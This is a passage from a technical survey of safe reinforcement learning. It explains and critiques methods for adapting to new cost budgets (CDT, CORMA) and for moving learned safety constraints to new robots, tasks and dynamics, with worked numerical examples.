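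A theorem bounds CCPO's excess cost, and the bound shrinks as the number of training budgets grows. But the bound holds only within an interval that those budgets divide evenly. Four of the ten unseen budgets (10, 15, 65 and 70) lie outside the training range of 20 to 60, and the reported averages combine them with the six inside it.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer: counting down what is left

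CCPO needs to interact with the simulator during training. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model called CDT on a fixed set of recorded runs. CDT is a transformer, the type of sequence model behind most language models. It learns to predict the recorded action from the recent states and actions and, for each step, the reward and cost still to come in the recorded run (the reward-to-go and cost-to-go).

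At deployment the future is unknown, so the user enters targets in place of the recorded totals. After each step, the system subtracts what has just happened:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t .$$

Suppose the user wants a reward of 80 at a cost of at most 10, and the next action earns 2 and costs 1. The reward-to-go becomes $80 - 2 = 78$ and the cost-to-go becomes $10 - 1 = 9$, and the model chooses its next action given these two numbers. To impose a stricter limit, the user sets a lower initial cost-to-go. Updating the cost-to-go after each action requires knowing that action's true cost, $c_t$, while the agent is acting.

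The reward and cost targets can conflict. If the best recorded run with a cost of 10 or less earned a reward of 60, a request for 80 could lead the model to exceed the cost limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore add relabelled copies of good safe runs to the archive. If the run that earned 60 had a cost of 8, a copy could keep the same states and actions but add 20 to every reward-to-go and 2 to every cost-to-go. The model then learns to respond to the impossible request with the best safe behaviour available.

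With this relabelling and a limit of 10, CDT's average cost over five tasks was 0.72 times the limit, and it stayed within the limit on each task. Without the relabelled runs, the average rose to 1.54 times the limit. An ordinary decision transformer with a cost-to-go input but none of the other changes averaged 4.42 times the limit.

When Liu, Guo and colleagues varied the target cost without retraining, CDT's actual cost followed the target and stayed below it. For targets above the highest cost in the archive, the actual cost levelled off. That is safe, but generalising to looser limits is easy, because a policy that obeys a strict limit also obeys a looser one.

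Tight limits are harder to meet. *SaFormer* (2023), a similar model, met 11 of 12 limits within the range of its data. It missed only the tightest setting, the 10th percentile of recorded costs, in an archive of only 202 runs. *GAS* (2026) found that on more complex tasks CDT broke tight limits and became too cautious as the limits loosened.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to CDT treating its reward target and its cost budget alike. The agent should aim for the target but only has to stay within the budget. In training, however, a cost-to-go of 10 always comes from a run that went on to cost exactly 10, apart from the relabelled copies. Few runs in an archive end close to any particular limit, so the model has few examples of how to behave there. Su and colleagues remove every run that exceeds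 the limit and raise the cost-to-go of the others until each starts at the limit. A run with a cost of 3 then becomes an example of acceptable behaviour under a budget of 10. Their method met the constraints on 35 of 38 tasks. It is less flexible, however, because both the filter and the shift depend on one budget chosen before training.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the adjustable target and adds guidance from a learned value function. It attributes CDT's weaker control of cost to noisy cost-to-go values in offline data. Other methods that adapt to new tasks don't necessarily respond to a changed cost budget. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), baselines that updated their parameters on each new task performed the same whatever cost target they received.

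### CORMA: several budgets at once

*CORMA* extends the countdown to tasks with two or three budgets, giving each constraint its own cost-to-go. Its simulated robots must limit collisions or boundary crossings, time spent moving too fast and, in the harder tasks, time spent moving too slowly. A reward target that is realistic under one budget may be far too high under another, so CORMA estimates a suitable target at every step instead of leaving the choice to the user.

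It does this with one small network, called an expert, for each constraint. An expert reads the recent history with only its own constraint's cost-to-go and outputs a normal distribution over the reward-to-go, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Another network, the router, reads the current state and the fraction of each budget that remains, and gives the experts weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. CORMA then multiplies the experts' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. This product of experts is again a normal distribution, with mean

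$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i / \sigma_i^2} .$$

Suppose the collision expert predicts a reward of 60 with a variance of 25, and the speed expert predicts 90 with a variance of 100. With equal weights, the combined mean is 66, below the plain average of 75 because the collision expert is more certain. If the router raises the collision expert's weight to 0.8, the mean falls to about 62. It never falls below 60, so the most cautious expert can lower the target but cannot rule it out.

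CORMA draws a reward target from the combined distribution and passes it, with the history and all the costs-to-go, to a decoder that chooses the action. The experts and the decoder use Mamba, a sequence model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of its input, whereas a transformer's grows with the square of that length. This is a disadvantage for transformers when every constraint adds another number to the input at each step. CORMA took 0.005 seconds to choose an action, compared with 0.008 for CDT.

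Training has three stages:

1. The action decoder learns to predict the recorded actions from the recorded rewards-to-go and costs-to-go. Its parameters are then fixed.
2. Each expert learns from the half of the runs with the lowest cost for its constraint, and among those only from the fifth with the highest reward. The experts' parameters are then fixed too.
3. The router learns weights that make the recorded reward-to-go as likely as possible, using an equal share of runs from each expert's data.

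Training in separate stages greatly reduced the safety cost. On four tasks with three constraints, training all the parts jointly gave an average cost of 2.48 times the budget on the worst constraint, compared with 0.94 times for the staged version. Letting the experts change while the router trained gave 1.38 times the budget.

### How far the new budgets are from the old ones

*CORMA* measures how unfamiliar a combination of budgets is by its distance from the nearest combination in training. For $N$ constraints with new budgets $b_i$ and trained budgets $b'_i$, the distance is

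$$d = \min_{b' \in \text{seen}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{b_i - b'_i}{b'_i}\right)^2}.$$

This is roughly the typical percentage change. If the nearest trained budgets are 20, 40 and 40 and the new ones are 19, 42 and 40, the changes are −5, +5 and 0 per cent, and $d$ is 0.041.

| Region | Distance from trained budgets |
|---|---|
| Seen | 0 |
| Slight | above 0, up to 0.05 |
| Moderate | above 0.05, up to 0.10 |
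| Severe | above 0.10, up to 0.15 |

The changes labelled "severe" are fairly small. The severe region extends to a change of 15 per cent if all the budgets change by the same proportion, or 26 per cent if only one of three changes. Cutting the warehouse's only limit from 20 seconds to 10 gives a distance of 0.5, more than three times the largest in the experiments.

CORMA scores safety by dividing each constraint's total cost by its budget and taking the largest result, called Cost-N. A Cost-N of at most 1 means that the robot met every budget. A robot that uses 90 per cent of one budget, 75 per cent of another and 102 per cent of a third has a Cost-N of 1.02, which counts as unsafe.

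The main zero-shot experiment covers nine tasks with three constraints each. The table below shows the three circling tasks, for a ball (BC-v3), a car (CC-v3) and a drone (DC-v3), followed by totals for all nine. Each entry gives reward on a scale from 0 to 100, then Cost-N. CDT-MC is CDT with one cost-to-go per constraint. The row after CDT-MC is CORMA without its experts and router, and CORDT is CORMA with a transformer as its action decoder.

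| Method | BC-v3 | CC-v3 | DC-v3 | Average of nine tasks | Tasks with Cost-N at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT-MC | 78.0 / 2.15 | 86.7 / 1.65 | 90.5 / 2.14 | 85.2 / 1.85 | 0 |
| CORMA without experts | 68.5 / 1.80 | 77.2 / 1.41 | 87.0 / 2.33 | 82.1 / 1.48 | 2 |
| CORDT | 72.4 / 1.45 | 75.5 / 1.28 | 85.2 / 1.65 | 81.9 / 1.20 | 3 |
| CORMA | 80.2 / 0.98 | 72.0 / 0.97 | 85.3 / 0.99 | 82.4 / 0.97 | 9 |

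CORMA met the budgets on all nine tasks, and its average reward was less than three points below CDT-MC's. The comparison leaves out CAPS and CCAC, two methods built for changing budgets, although the paper includes both in its tests on budgets used in training. CAPS switches between policies with different trade-offs, and CCAC uses the budget as an input to its policy and value functions.

This result is hard to interpret because every unseen combination in the experiment comes from the slight region. On trained budgets, CORMA's Cost-N for DC-v3 was 0.95. If all three budgets fell by 5 per cent and the drone behaved exactly as before, its Cost-N would rise to $0.95/0.95 = 1.00$, which still passes. Some of the new combinations also include looser budgets, which are easier to meet. Scores between 0.94 and 0.99 are therefore compatible with a policy that adapts very little.

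Some of the baselines' failures also occurred on trained budgets, so they aren't all failures to generalise. CDT-MC broke at least one budget in 14 of 15 trained combinations on the circling tasks with three constraints. CORDT's failure on DC-v3 is more clearly one of generalisation. It was safe on four of the five trained combinations, with a worst Cost-N of 1.12 across all five, but reached 1.65 on the unseen ones. CORDT shares CORMA's experts and router, so those parts alone did not make the drone safe under slightly different budgets.

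CORMA exceeded a budget in 4 of 30 trained combinations, including two on CC-v3 with a Cost-N of 1.09. The zero-shot results give only one figure per task, so they would not show a similar mix of passes and failures among the unseen combinations.

For moderate and severe shifts, *CORMA* reports results only for the DC-v3 task, in plots without a table of values. CORMA kept all three costs within their budgets across the regions, while the baselines' violations grew with distance. Although limited to one task, these results are better evidence of adaptation, provided the combinations include tightened budgets, because a drone that ignored a uniform cut of 15 per cent would go from 0.95 to about 1.12 times its budget.

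Another experiment removed every run that met all the target budgets from the archive, so CORMA had to combine parts of runs that each broke at least one budget. CORMA was safe on all 12 tasks, with an average Cost-N of 0.97, while CORDT was safe on five and CDT-MC on one. This is a harder test of planning within several limits than changing the limits by 5 per cent.

The paper also derives a bound on how much the cost under new budgets can differ from that of an ideal policy. Part of the bound grows with the square of the run's length. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, 200 steps and a combined error of 0.001 per step, that part alone allows the total cost to differ from the ideal policy's by about 40. The bound also depends on the assumption that the errors stay small under new budgets, which is what needs to be shown.

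### What a new budget leaves unchanged

The results support interpolation between numerical limits, with some evidence of modest extrapolation. None of these experiments tests whether the system can identify what is unsafe. In CORMA and CDT, the simulator reports each cost and the system subtracts it from the remaining budget. CORMA's collision expert, despite its name, predicts reward and does not detect collisions. The action decoder must have learned which actions tend to keep collision costs low, but it could have done so by recognising obstacles or by learning the routes that low-cost runs usually take. Varying the budget on the same tasks does not distinguish between these explanations.

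As with RCI, a smaller budget limits how often the robot may break the rule but does not make the rule stricter. The adjustable threshold in *AnySafe*, by contrast, changes the size of the failure set. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that where the agent must never enter an unsafe state, any positive budget is a mistake, because it permits some violations and encodes an arbitrary idea of "acceptable risk". For such rules, being able to adapt to many budgets is of little use.

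A learned cost could in principle replace the simulator's cost in the countdown, but CCPO, CDT and CORMA were all tested with true costs. The replacement would fail if the learned cost were concentrated around the old limit, as the costs TraCeS learns tend to be. The warehouse robot's remaining budget would then hardly fall until the robot had overstayed a new limit of 10 seconds.

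## Moving a learned cost to another robot or task

Replacing the robot or its task is a larger change than setting a new budget, and most experiments on such replacements use learned costs. If a cost learned from one warehouse robot also works for a four-legged robot, the supervisor doesn't have to label several thousand more runs.

The standard test has four steps:

1. Learn a cost from the behaviour of one agent, the source, using only inputs that the second agent also has.
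2. Freeze the cost.
3. Train the second agent, the target, against the frozen cost with an ordinary constrained algorithm.
4. Measure the target's reward and its true cost, which the learner never received.

The last step requires measuring both violations and reward, because a cost that forbids nearly everything produces few violations but hardly any reward, and one that forbids nothing allows high reward with many violations. Experimenters therefore compare the target agent with one trained on the true cost, one trained on no cost, or both.

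### An ant, a point and a broken ant

Anwar and colleagues ran the first widely copied version of this test in a paper for the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method learns an unknown constraint from an expert who obeys it, and needs the reward function and a simulator without the constraint. A network $\zeta(s,a)$ gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted), and the cost is $1-\zeta$.

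Training alternates between two steps. A policy first maximises the reward while keeping the current cost close to zero. The network then changes in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{expert}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{policy}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\big],$$

where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the values along a run. The first term raises $\zeta$ where the expert goes and the second lowers it where the policy goes, so the two roughly cancel where both go. If the policy finds a rewarding shortcut that the expert never takes, only the second term applies and the shortcut becomes costly. An extra term pulls $\zeta$ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

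The source agent was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from its starting point. It moves backwards more easily than forwards, but the true constraint forbade every position with $x < -3$. One target was Point, a simple robot that earns reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. Point has no legs, so Anwar and colleagues relearned the cost for that transfer from the ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. The other target was the same Ant with two legs disabled, which changes its dynamics.

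The experiments compared the new method with two baselines. The first trained a classifier only once to tell the expert's runs from those of an unconstrained agent. The second adapted GAIL, an imitation method, and added $\log \zeta$ to the reward instead of treating the cost as a constraint. On the original Ant, the GAIL baseline matched the expert as well as the new method did. On the two new agents, both baselines had no violations but earned less than an agent trained without any constraint, even though the evaluation stopped that agent's run at its first violation. Of the new agents, only those trained on the new method's cost reached expert level.

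Anwar and colleagues conclude that the costs learned by the baselines were too restrictive. This error could not show up with the original Ant, because a cost can rule out large parts of the map without hindering an agent that has no reason to go there. Good results on the source agent are therefore weak evidence that a cost will work for another agent.

The forbidden region never changed. Its boundary at $x = -3$ cuts off about 40 per cent of Point's circle, so Point had to move in a new way, but the learned cost only had to reproduce the same boundary.

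In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers with ten training runs instead of five. Their method did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' method. It did much better than a GAIL baseline on both reward and violations, so this time the baseline's cost was not simply too strict. Baert and colleagues also note that benchmarks in this field mostly use simple location limits, and they call for constraints that involve several objects.

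### RLSF: from Point to a four-legged robot

Chirra and colleagues transferred a cost learned from labels. In their method, RLSF, an evaluator watches a run, divides it into segments, which may be as long as the whole run, and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The label shows whether anything unsafe happened, whereas the warehouse supervisor's mark shows whether a total exceeded a limit. RLSF therefore learns which states are unsafe, but it cannot learn from its labels how many unsafe steps a run may contain, so the user has to supply that limit.

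Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that a state and action are safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of these values. The exact loss for an unsafe segment is $-\log(1 - \prod_t p(s_t,a_t))$, which becomes unreliable when segments are long. If a network rates each of 1,000 steps as 99 per cent safe, the product is about 0.00004, so the loss is almost zero even though the network has not identified any unsafe step.

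RLSF replaces this loss with a surrogate:

$$-\sum_t \log\big(1 - p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

This is what copies each segment's label to all its states. Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate is never smaller than the exact loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low exact one. The best solution is

$$p^* = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if $p^*$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. For example, a corner that appears 300 times in safe runs and 200 times in unsafe ones has $p^* = 0.6$ and costs nothing. If the counts are the other way round, it costs 1, however harmless it is. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its $p^*$ is 0.

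With enough labels, the learned cost errs only by being too cautious, but its errors depend on where the source robot went. If Point usually passes the harmless corner on its way to a hazard, the frozen cost will penalise the corner for every later robot, including one that turns safely there. The guarantee against missed hazards also assumes that the labels cover every state, and a new body may reach states that the old one never visited.

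In the transfer experiment, Chirra and colleagues trained Doggo, a four-legged robot, on costs learned from Point. They left the robot's acceleration and velocity out of the cost and kept its lidar readings, which indicate where goals, boundaries and obstacles are relative to the robot. Because these positions are relative, the cost cannot simply store a forbidden coordinate, as the cost for Anwar and colleagues' Point could. The table gives averages over three training runs.

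| Doggo's task | Cost used in training | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | True | 2.69 | 0.63% of steps in violation |
| Circle | Transferred from Point | 2.00 | 0.18% of steps in violation |
| Goal | True | 1.45 | 40.9 (limit 40) |
| Goal | Transferred from Point | 1.20 | 37.3 (limit 40) |

The transferred cost led to fewer violations and less reward than the true cost in both tasks, as an overcautious cost would, but in Goal both differences are within the spread between training runs. Chirra and colleagues describe the results as comparable to training with the true cost. That is fair for safety, but it overstates the reward in Circle, where Doggo earned about a quarter less.

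Only the Circle result tests a cost learned from labels on whole runs. In Goal, the obstacles are small and contacts brief, so the evaluator labelled every state separately and the method did not have to infer which states made a run unsafe. Doggo also made little progress in Goal. Even with the true cost, it earned a reward of 1.45, compared with 26.2 for Point's best run, so the experiment provides little evidence about states that only a competent Doggo would reach.

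RLSF's cost counts unsafe steps, so a user could in principle pair it with a limit of 20 instead of 40. This is an advantage over TraCeS's cost when the limit changes, but the transfer experiment kept the limit at 40.

### Too lenient in one direction, too strict in the other

Doggo did the same tasks as Point. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) varied the robot and the task separately. The robots were Point and Car, which has two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task the robot drives to a target, and in Push it pushes a box there. The true cost depends only on hazards on the floor, so the right rule is the same for all four combinations of robot and task.

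A one-class decision tree learns from examples of a single kind, here the steps of an expert trained on the true constraint. It encloses those steps in boxes, and any step outside the boxes costs 1. The boxes have 20 dimensions: acceleration and velocity along two axes, and 16 lidar readings that rise to 1 when the robot is in a hazard. The tree can be written as a readable list of rules, and the method deletes the rules that the new agent rarely breaks in training.

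Each entry below gives the reward, then the true cost, averaged over ten trials.

| Rules learned in | Tested in PointGoal | PointPush | CarGoal | CarPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 13.9; 27.9 | 0.6; 54.5 | 4.9; 35.1 | 0.7; 47.4 |
| PointPush | 0.5; 4.5 | 0.6; 26.2 | 0.1; 6.5 | 0.4; 18.7 |
| CarGoal | 12.2; 41.0 | 0.9; 50.3 | 15.1; 33.7 | 0.7; 48.7 |
| CarPush | 0.1; 13.9 | 0.5; 25.7 | 0.3; 14.4 | 0.5; 24.6 |

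Transferring learned rules to a different robot in the same task partly worked. With rules from CarGoal, Point earned a reward of 12.2 in the Goal task, close to the 13.9 it earned with its own rules, but its cost rose from 27.9 to 41.0. With Point's rules, Car's cost hardly changed, but its reward fell by two thirds.

The learned rules failed to transfer between tasks. Rules learned in Goal were too lenient in Push, where they roughly doubled the true cost for both robots. Rules learned in Push were too strict in Goal, where they cut Point's cost from 27.9 to 4.5 but also its reward from 13.9 to 0.5, so the robot had practically stopped doing the task.

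Baert and colleagues inspected the rules and found that those learned from Push were more restrictive. The tree has no examples of forbidden behaviour, so its boxes depend on what the expert did. Push is much harder than Goal, and even experts trained on the true constraint earn little reward in it. Their runs probably cover a narrower range of movements, which leads to tighter boxes. Goal experts range more widely, so their boxes may allow a robot to approach hazards in ways that are harmless when it is driving past but not when it is manoeuvring around the box in Push.

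A learned cost can include regularities in the expert's behaviour that the true cost does not require. The rules learned in PointGoal begin with limits on acceleration and speed because the expert never went faster, although the true cost contains neither limit. A similar limit learned from an expert pushing a box could plausibly explain the poor rewards in Goal.

Changing the tree's depth does not remove the problem. A deeper tree has tighter boxes and tends to lower both cost and reward, while a shallower one is more permissive. Baert and colleagues chose the best depth for each environment, but a single depth cannot make the boxes tighter for one new task and looser for another. They conclude that transfer between tasks needs substantial improvement.

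### Sharing a sense of danger instead of a cost

A system can also transfer a prediction of danger while the new environment supplies the cost. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict how many steps separate a state from the next unsafe one. The network outputs a probability distribution over a fixed horizon (80 steps in their navigation tasks), divided into four-step bins. Suppose a robot has passed a doorway ten times. Three times it entered a hazard 5 to 8 steps later, and the other times it stayed clear for the whole horizon. The ideal output for the doorway assigns a probability of 0.3 to the bin for 5 to 8 steps and 0.7 to the last bin.

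The policy receives this distribution as an extra input. The network learns from runs by many recent policies, not just the current one. Mani and colleagues argue that it therefore describes the state more than the behaviour of any one policy. In their tests, training on these runs worked better than training only on the current policy's runs.

To test reuse, researchers trained the cost network on a task in which the Point robot presses buttons in order while avoiding wrong buttons, moving objects and hazards. They then froze the network and trained a new policy to drive to a goal among hazards. The two tasks contain different objects, so they first merged the lidar inputs into one format that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

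With the frozen network, the new policy learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than one trained by the same algorithm without it. However, a network trained from scratch on the goal task led to better final performance. Mani and colleagues attribute this to unsafe states being distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the old network removed most of the disadvantage and kept the early gain in safety. A frozen network trained under a cost limit of 10 also sped up learning under other limits.

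These gains are useful, but the policy still received the true cost throughout its training on the new task. The experiment shows that knowledge of nearby danger carries over, but not whether it could replace the cost signal. The representation also misses some distant hazards, as Mani and colleagues acknowledge. An agent at the start of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard is already unsafe, but the state looks safe because the hazard lies beyond the horizon.

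Anwar et al. and Chirra et al. remove information about the robot's body so that the cost will fit a new robot. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) include this information, because a command that is safe for a short arm can make a long one collide. They train one safety filter on several two-armed robots and give it the position, orientation and velocity of every link in each arm. The filter estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle and overrides an action if it predicts a collision. The distance to the obstacle comes from the simulator's geometry, so the system does not have to learn what counts as a failure.

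The filter was trained on four robots and tested on a fifth, with each of five robots held out in turn. Without the filter, the robots hit the obstacle in 64.1 per cent of runs because their planner ignored it. The filter reduced this to 39.8 per cent on robots it was trained on and 49.8 per cent on held-out ones. Among the held-out robots, the collision rate fell from 75.2 to 40.0 per cent for ARX-X5 but rose from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent for Piper.

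Filters trained on a single robot did somewhat worse on unfamiliar robots, at 54.4 per cent, though the gap is smaller than the variation between trained filters. The vision and robot encoder that Tabbara and colleagues built on may also have been trained on the held-out robots. Transfer to a new robot therefore remains difficult even when the definition of failure is given and the tasks are familiar.

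### Several tasks, one constraint

The decision trees went wrong because experts in a single task left much of the possible behaviour unexplored. Demonstrations from several tasks can fill some of these gaps. Suppose a delivery robot has four aisles to choose from, and only aisle A is forbidden. An expert takes the best permitted route, and the table shows that choice along with the reward for each route.

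| Delivery | Aisle A | Aisle B | Aisle C | Aisle D | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North dock | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | B |
| South dock | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 | C |
| Workshop | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | D |

An observer can infer from the first delivery that A is forbidden, because the expert passed up a reward of 10, and that B is permitted. The expert had no reason to use C or D even if they were permitted, so four constraints fit this behaviour: A alone, A with C, A with D, or A with both C and D. The delivery to the south dock shows that C is permitted, which leaves two candidates, and the delivery to the workshop rules out D, which leaves only A. These two deliveries alone would not have revealed that A is forbidden, because the expert's favourite route was permitted both times.

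A learner that saw only the first delivery and closed every unused aisle would send the robot to the south dock through B, for a reward of 4 instead of 9. The Push rules make the same error in Goal. A learner that closed only A would be right here, but it would have sent the robot through C even if C had also been forbidden.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a game. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of a function $f$ over a run under policy $\pi$. For each task $k$, a policy player looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the current constraint $c$:

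$$\max_{\pi^k}\ J(\pi^k, r^k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi^k, c) \le 0 .$$

A constraint player then chooses a single $c$ for all $K$ tasks, to make the policies look as bad as possible in comparison with the experts:

$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ J(\pi^k, c) - J(\pi_E^k, c) \big] .$$

Here $\pi_E^k$ is the expert for task $k$. In practice the constraint player takes all earlier policies into account, and an extra term keeps its choice from changing too abruptly. The game requires that the reward for every task is known and that all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint.

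With a single task, this game tends to produce constraints that are too strict. Learning algorithms often add randomness to a policy, so the policy occasionally enters every aisle, and the constraint player gains by penalising each aisle that the expert did not use. With several tasks, penalising C also penalises the expert who delivered to the south dock, so the constraint player no longer gains from it.

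#### When an unseen task is safe

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the learned constraint also protects a robot on a new task. The geometric condition identifies the constraint itself. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected total cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a flat boundary separates safe policies from unsafe ones. Finding the boundary requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal for its task and lie on the boundary, meaning it could get more reward by violating the constraint. No expert's frequencies may be a mixture of the others'. They prove that such experts determine the constraint up to its scale.

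This is a very strong requirement. A grid of 100 cells with four moves in each would need 400 suitable experts. In the aisle example, the deliveries to the south dock and the workshop would not qualify, because those experts lost nothing by following the rule. Kim and colleagues consider full identification too ambitious, since a robot may never have a reason to visit most of the states where the constraint is uncertain.

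The statistical condition asks for less. It assumes that training tasks and new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, that the experts are safe on average, and that every candidate constraint leaves at least one policy available. Let $|\mathcal{F}|$ be the number of candidate constraints, $T$ the length of a run, $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. The proof requires about

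$$K \ge \frac{(2T)^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

training tasks. On new tasks, the policies' average true cost then exceeds the experts' by at most $3\varepsilon T$, plus a term that shrinks as the game continues, and their average reward is at most $2\varepsilon T$ lower.

For runs of 100 steps, 1,000 candidate constraints, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 21 million tasks and still allows an excess cost of 30. Far fewer tasks may be enough in practice, because the bound covers the worst case. For safety, it matters more that the guarantee concerns an average over tasks. The average can still be excellent if 99 deliveries in 100 are harmless and the other goes through a forbidden aisle. The guarantee also does not cover kinds of task that were absent from the training distribution, as Push was for rules learned in Goal.

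#### Ten routes through one maze

The main experiment used an Ant in a simulated maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained ten networks separately and combined their outputs, but this failed whether they used the average or the maximum. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered the approximate layout of the maze. The policies matched the experts' reward and violations without interacting with the real walls.

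The comparison is good evidence for learning from the tasks jointly, since the separate networks used the same demonstrations. But all ten tasks were part of the training, so the experiment does not test the guarantee for unseen tasks. The maze also stayed the same, and the network took the ant's position as its input, so it could succeed by storing a map of the maze, as could the cost for Anwar and colleagues' Point robot. Adding an eleventh goal in the same maze would not test whether the network could recognise a wall elsewhere.

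The game requires a known reward, which is another practical obstacle because people who demonstrate a task rarely write down what they are optimising. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer both the reward and the constraint from demonstrations. They learn an overall reward that explains the expert's behaviour, attribute as much of it as possible to the task, and treat the remainder as the constraint. The user chooses which features the task reward may depend on. In their tray-carrying task, these were the positions of the tray and the goal. Those positions cannot explain why the expert keeps the object within 15 degrees of upright, so the method treats that behaviour as part of the constraint.

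The robot then combines this remainder with a reward for a new task. Across three simulated tasks, the method's success rate in new scenarios was up to 72 per cent higher than that of the next best method. The tray tests used three types of object, and half of the tests used randomly chosen new start and goal positions. However, the method cannot separate rules from habits, so if the expert also carried every tray slowly for no particular reason, the slowness would become part of the constraint.

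## What happens when the dynamics change: constraints learned from safe demonstrations

A constraint learned from the expert with the tray could include that expert's habit of moving slowly. Learned constraints can also include an expert's physical limits, and adding more tasks does not remove those. For example, a vehicle that needs 20 metres to stop never drives at full speed 15 metres from a wall, whatever its task, so none of its demonstrations contains that state. A vehicle with better brakes could be in that state safely. If the learned constraint still forbids it, the constraint reflects the old vehicle's braking limits as well as the safety rule.

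### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

The *failure set* contains the states in which the agent has broken the constraint. Its *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which the agent will enter the failure set whatever it does. The tube includes the failure set itself, since an agent already there can no longer avoid it.

For a car driving straight at a wall, failure means touching the wall. A car with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. The tube contains every combination of speed and position that leaves less than this distance to the wall.

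| Speed | Stopping distance with brakes of 5 m/s² | With brakes of 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the wall, the car with the stronger brakes can stop with 5 metres to spare. The other car hits the wall at 5 m/s even if it brakes at once. The wall is in the same place for both cars, so the rule "do not touch the wall" gives them the same failure set, but their tubes differ because their brakes do.

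Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish a failure set from its tube. By definition, an expert that enters the tube later enters the failure set, so avoiding the failure set requires avoiding the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so avoiding the tube also avoids the failure set. The two constraints therefore permit exactly the same policies, and the best permitted policy is the same for any reward. Experts who obey "do not touch the wall" and experts who obey "never come too close to stop" produce the same demonstrations, however many tasks they perform. The same reasoning applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies inside the tube.

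The proof requires a budget of zero. Suppose a robot spends 30 steps unable to avoid the pedestrian lane, then slides into it and spends 5 steps there. At a cost of 1 per step, the run totals 5 if the cost applies only to the lane and 35 if it applies to the whole tube, so a budget of 20 allows the run in the first case but not the second. The runs must also last long enough for the failure to happen, because a recording that ends one second before a collision shows an expert inside the tube but no failure.

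### Why the learning algorithm returns the tube

Since both sets fit the demonstrations, the learning algorithm determines which one comes out. Qadri and colleagues analysed an ideal version of the game that Kim and colleagues devised for several tasks. They proved that it returns the tube after a single round:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and maximises reward plus entropy, a bonus for acting randomly. Because of the bonus, it visits every state at least occasionally.
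2. The expert maximises the same sum but obeys the true constraint. It visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, and no state inside it.
3. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. If $\rho(s)$ is the frequency of visits to state $s$, the best classifier assigns the cost

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

A state that accounts for 2 per cent of the learner's steps and 1 per cent of the expert's has a cost of $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the expert's share falls to 0.01 per cent, the cost rises to 5.3. The cost is infinite everywhere inside the tube, because the expert's share there is zero, and finite everywhere outside it.

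The second step's assumption of full coverage is the hardest to meet. A real archive is finite, so the experts may not visit every safe state, and the unvisited ones also have an expert share of zero. In practice, the learned set tends to include both the tube and these unvisited safe states.

For a robot with the same dynamics as the expert, the tube is more useful than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that it can speed up the search for a safe policy, because it rules out states where failure has become unavoidable but has not yet happened. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on their theorem to train a control barrier function, whose sign indicates whether a controller can stay safe indefinitely from a given state. This method also depends on which safe states the demonstrations cover. If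 the expert avoids some safe states that the assumed controller would visit, the learned constraint includes those states.

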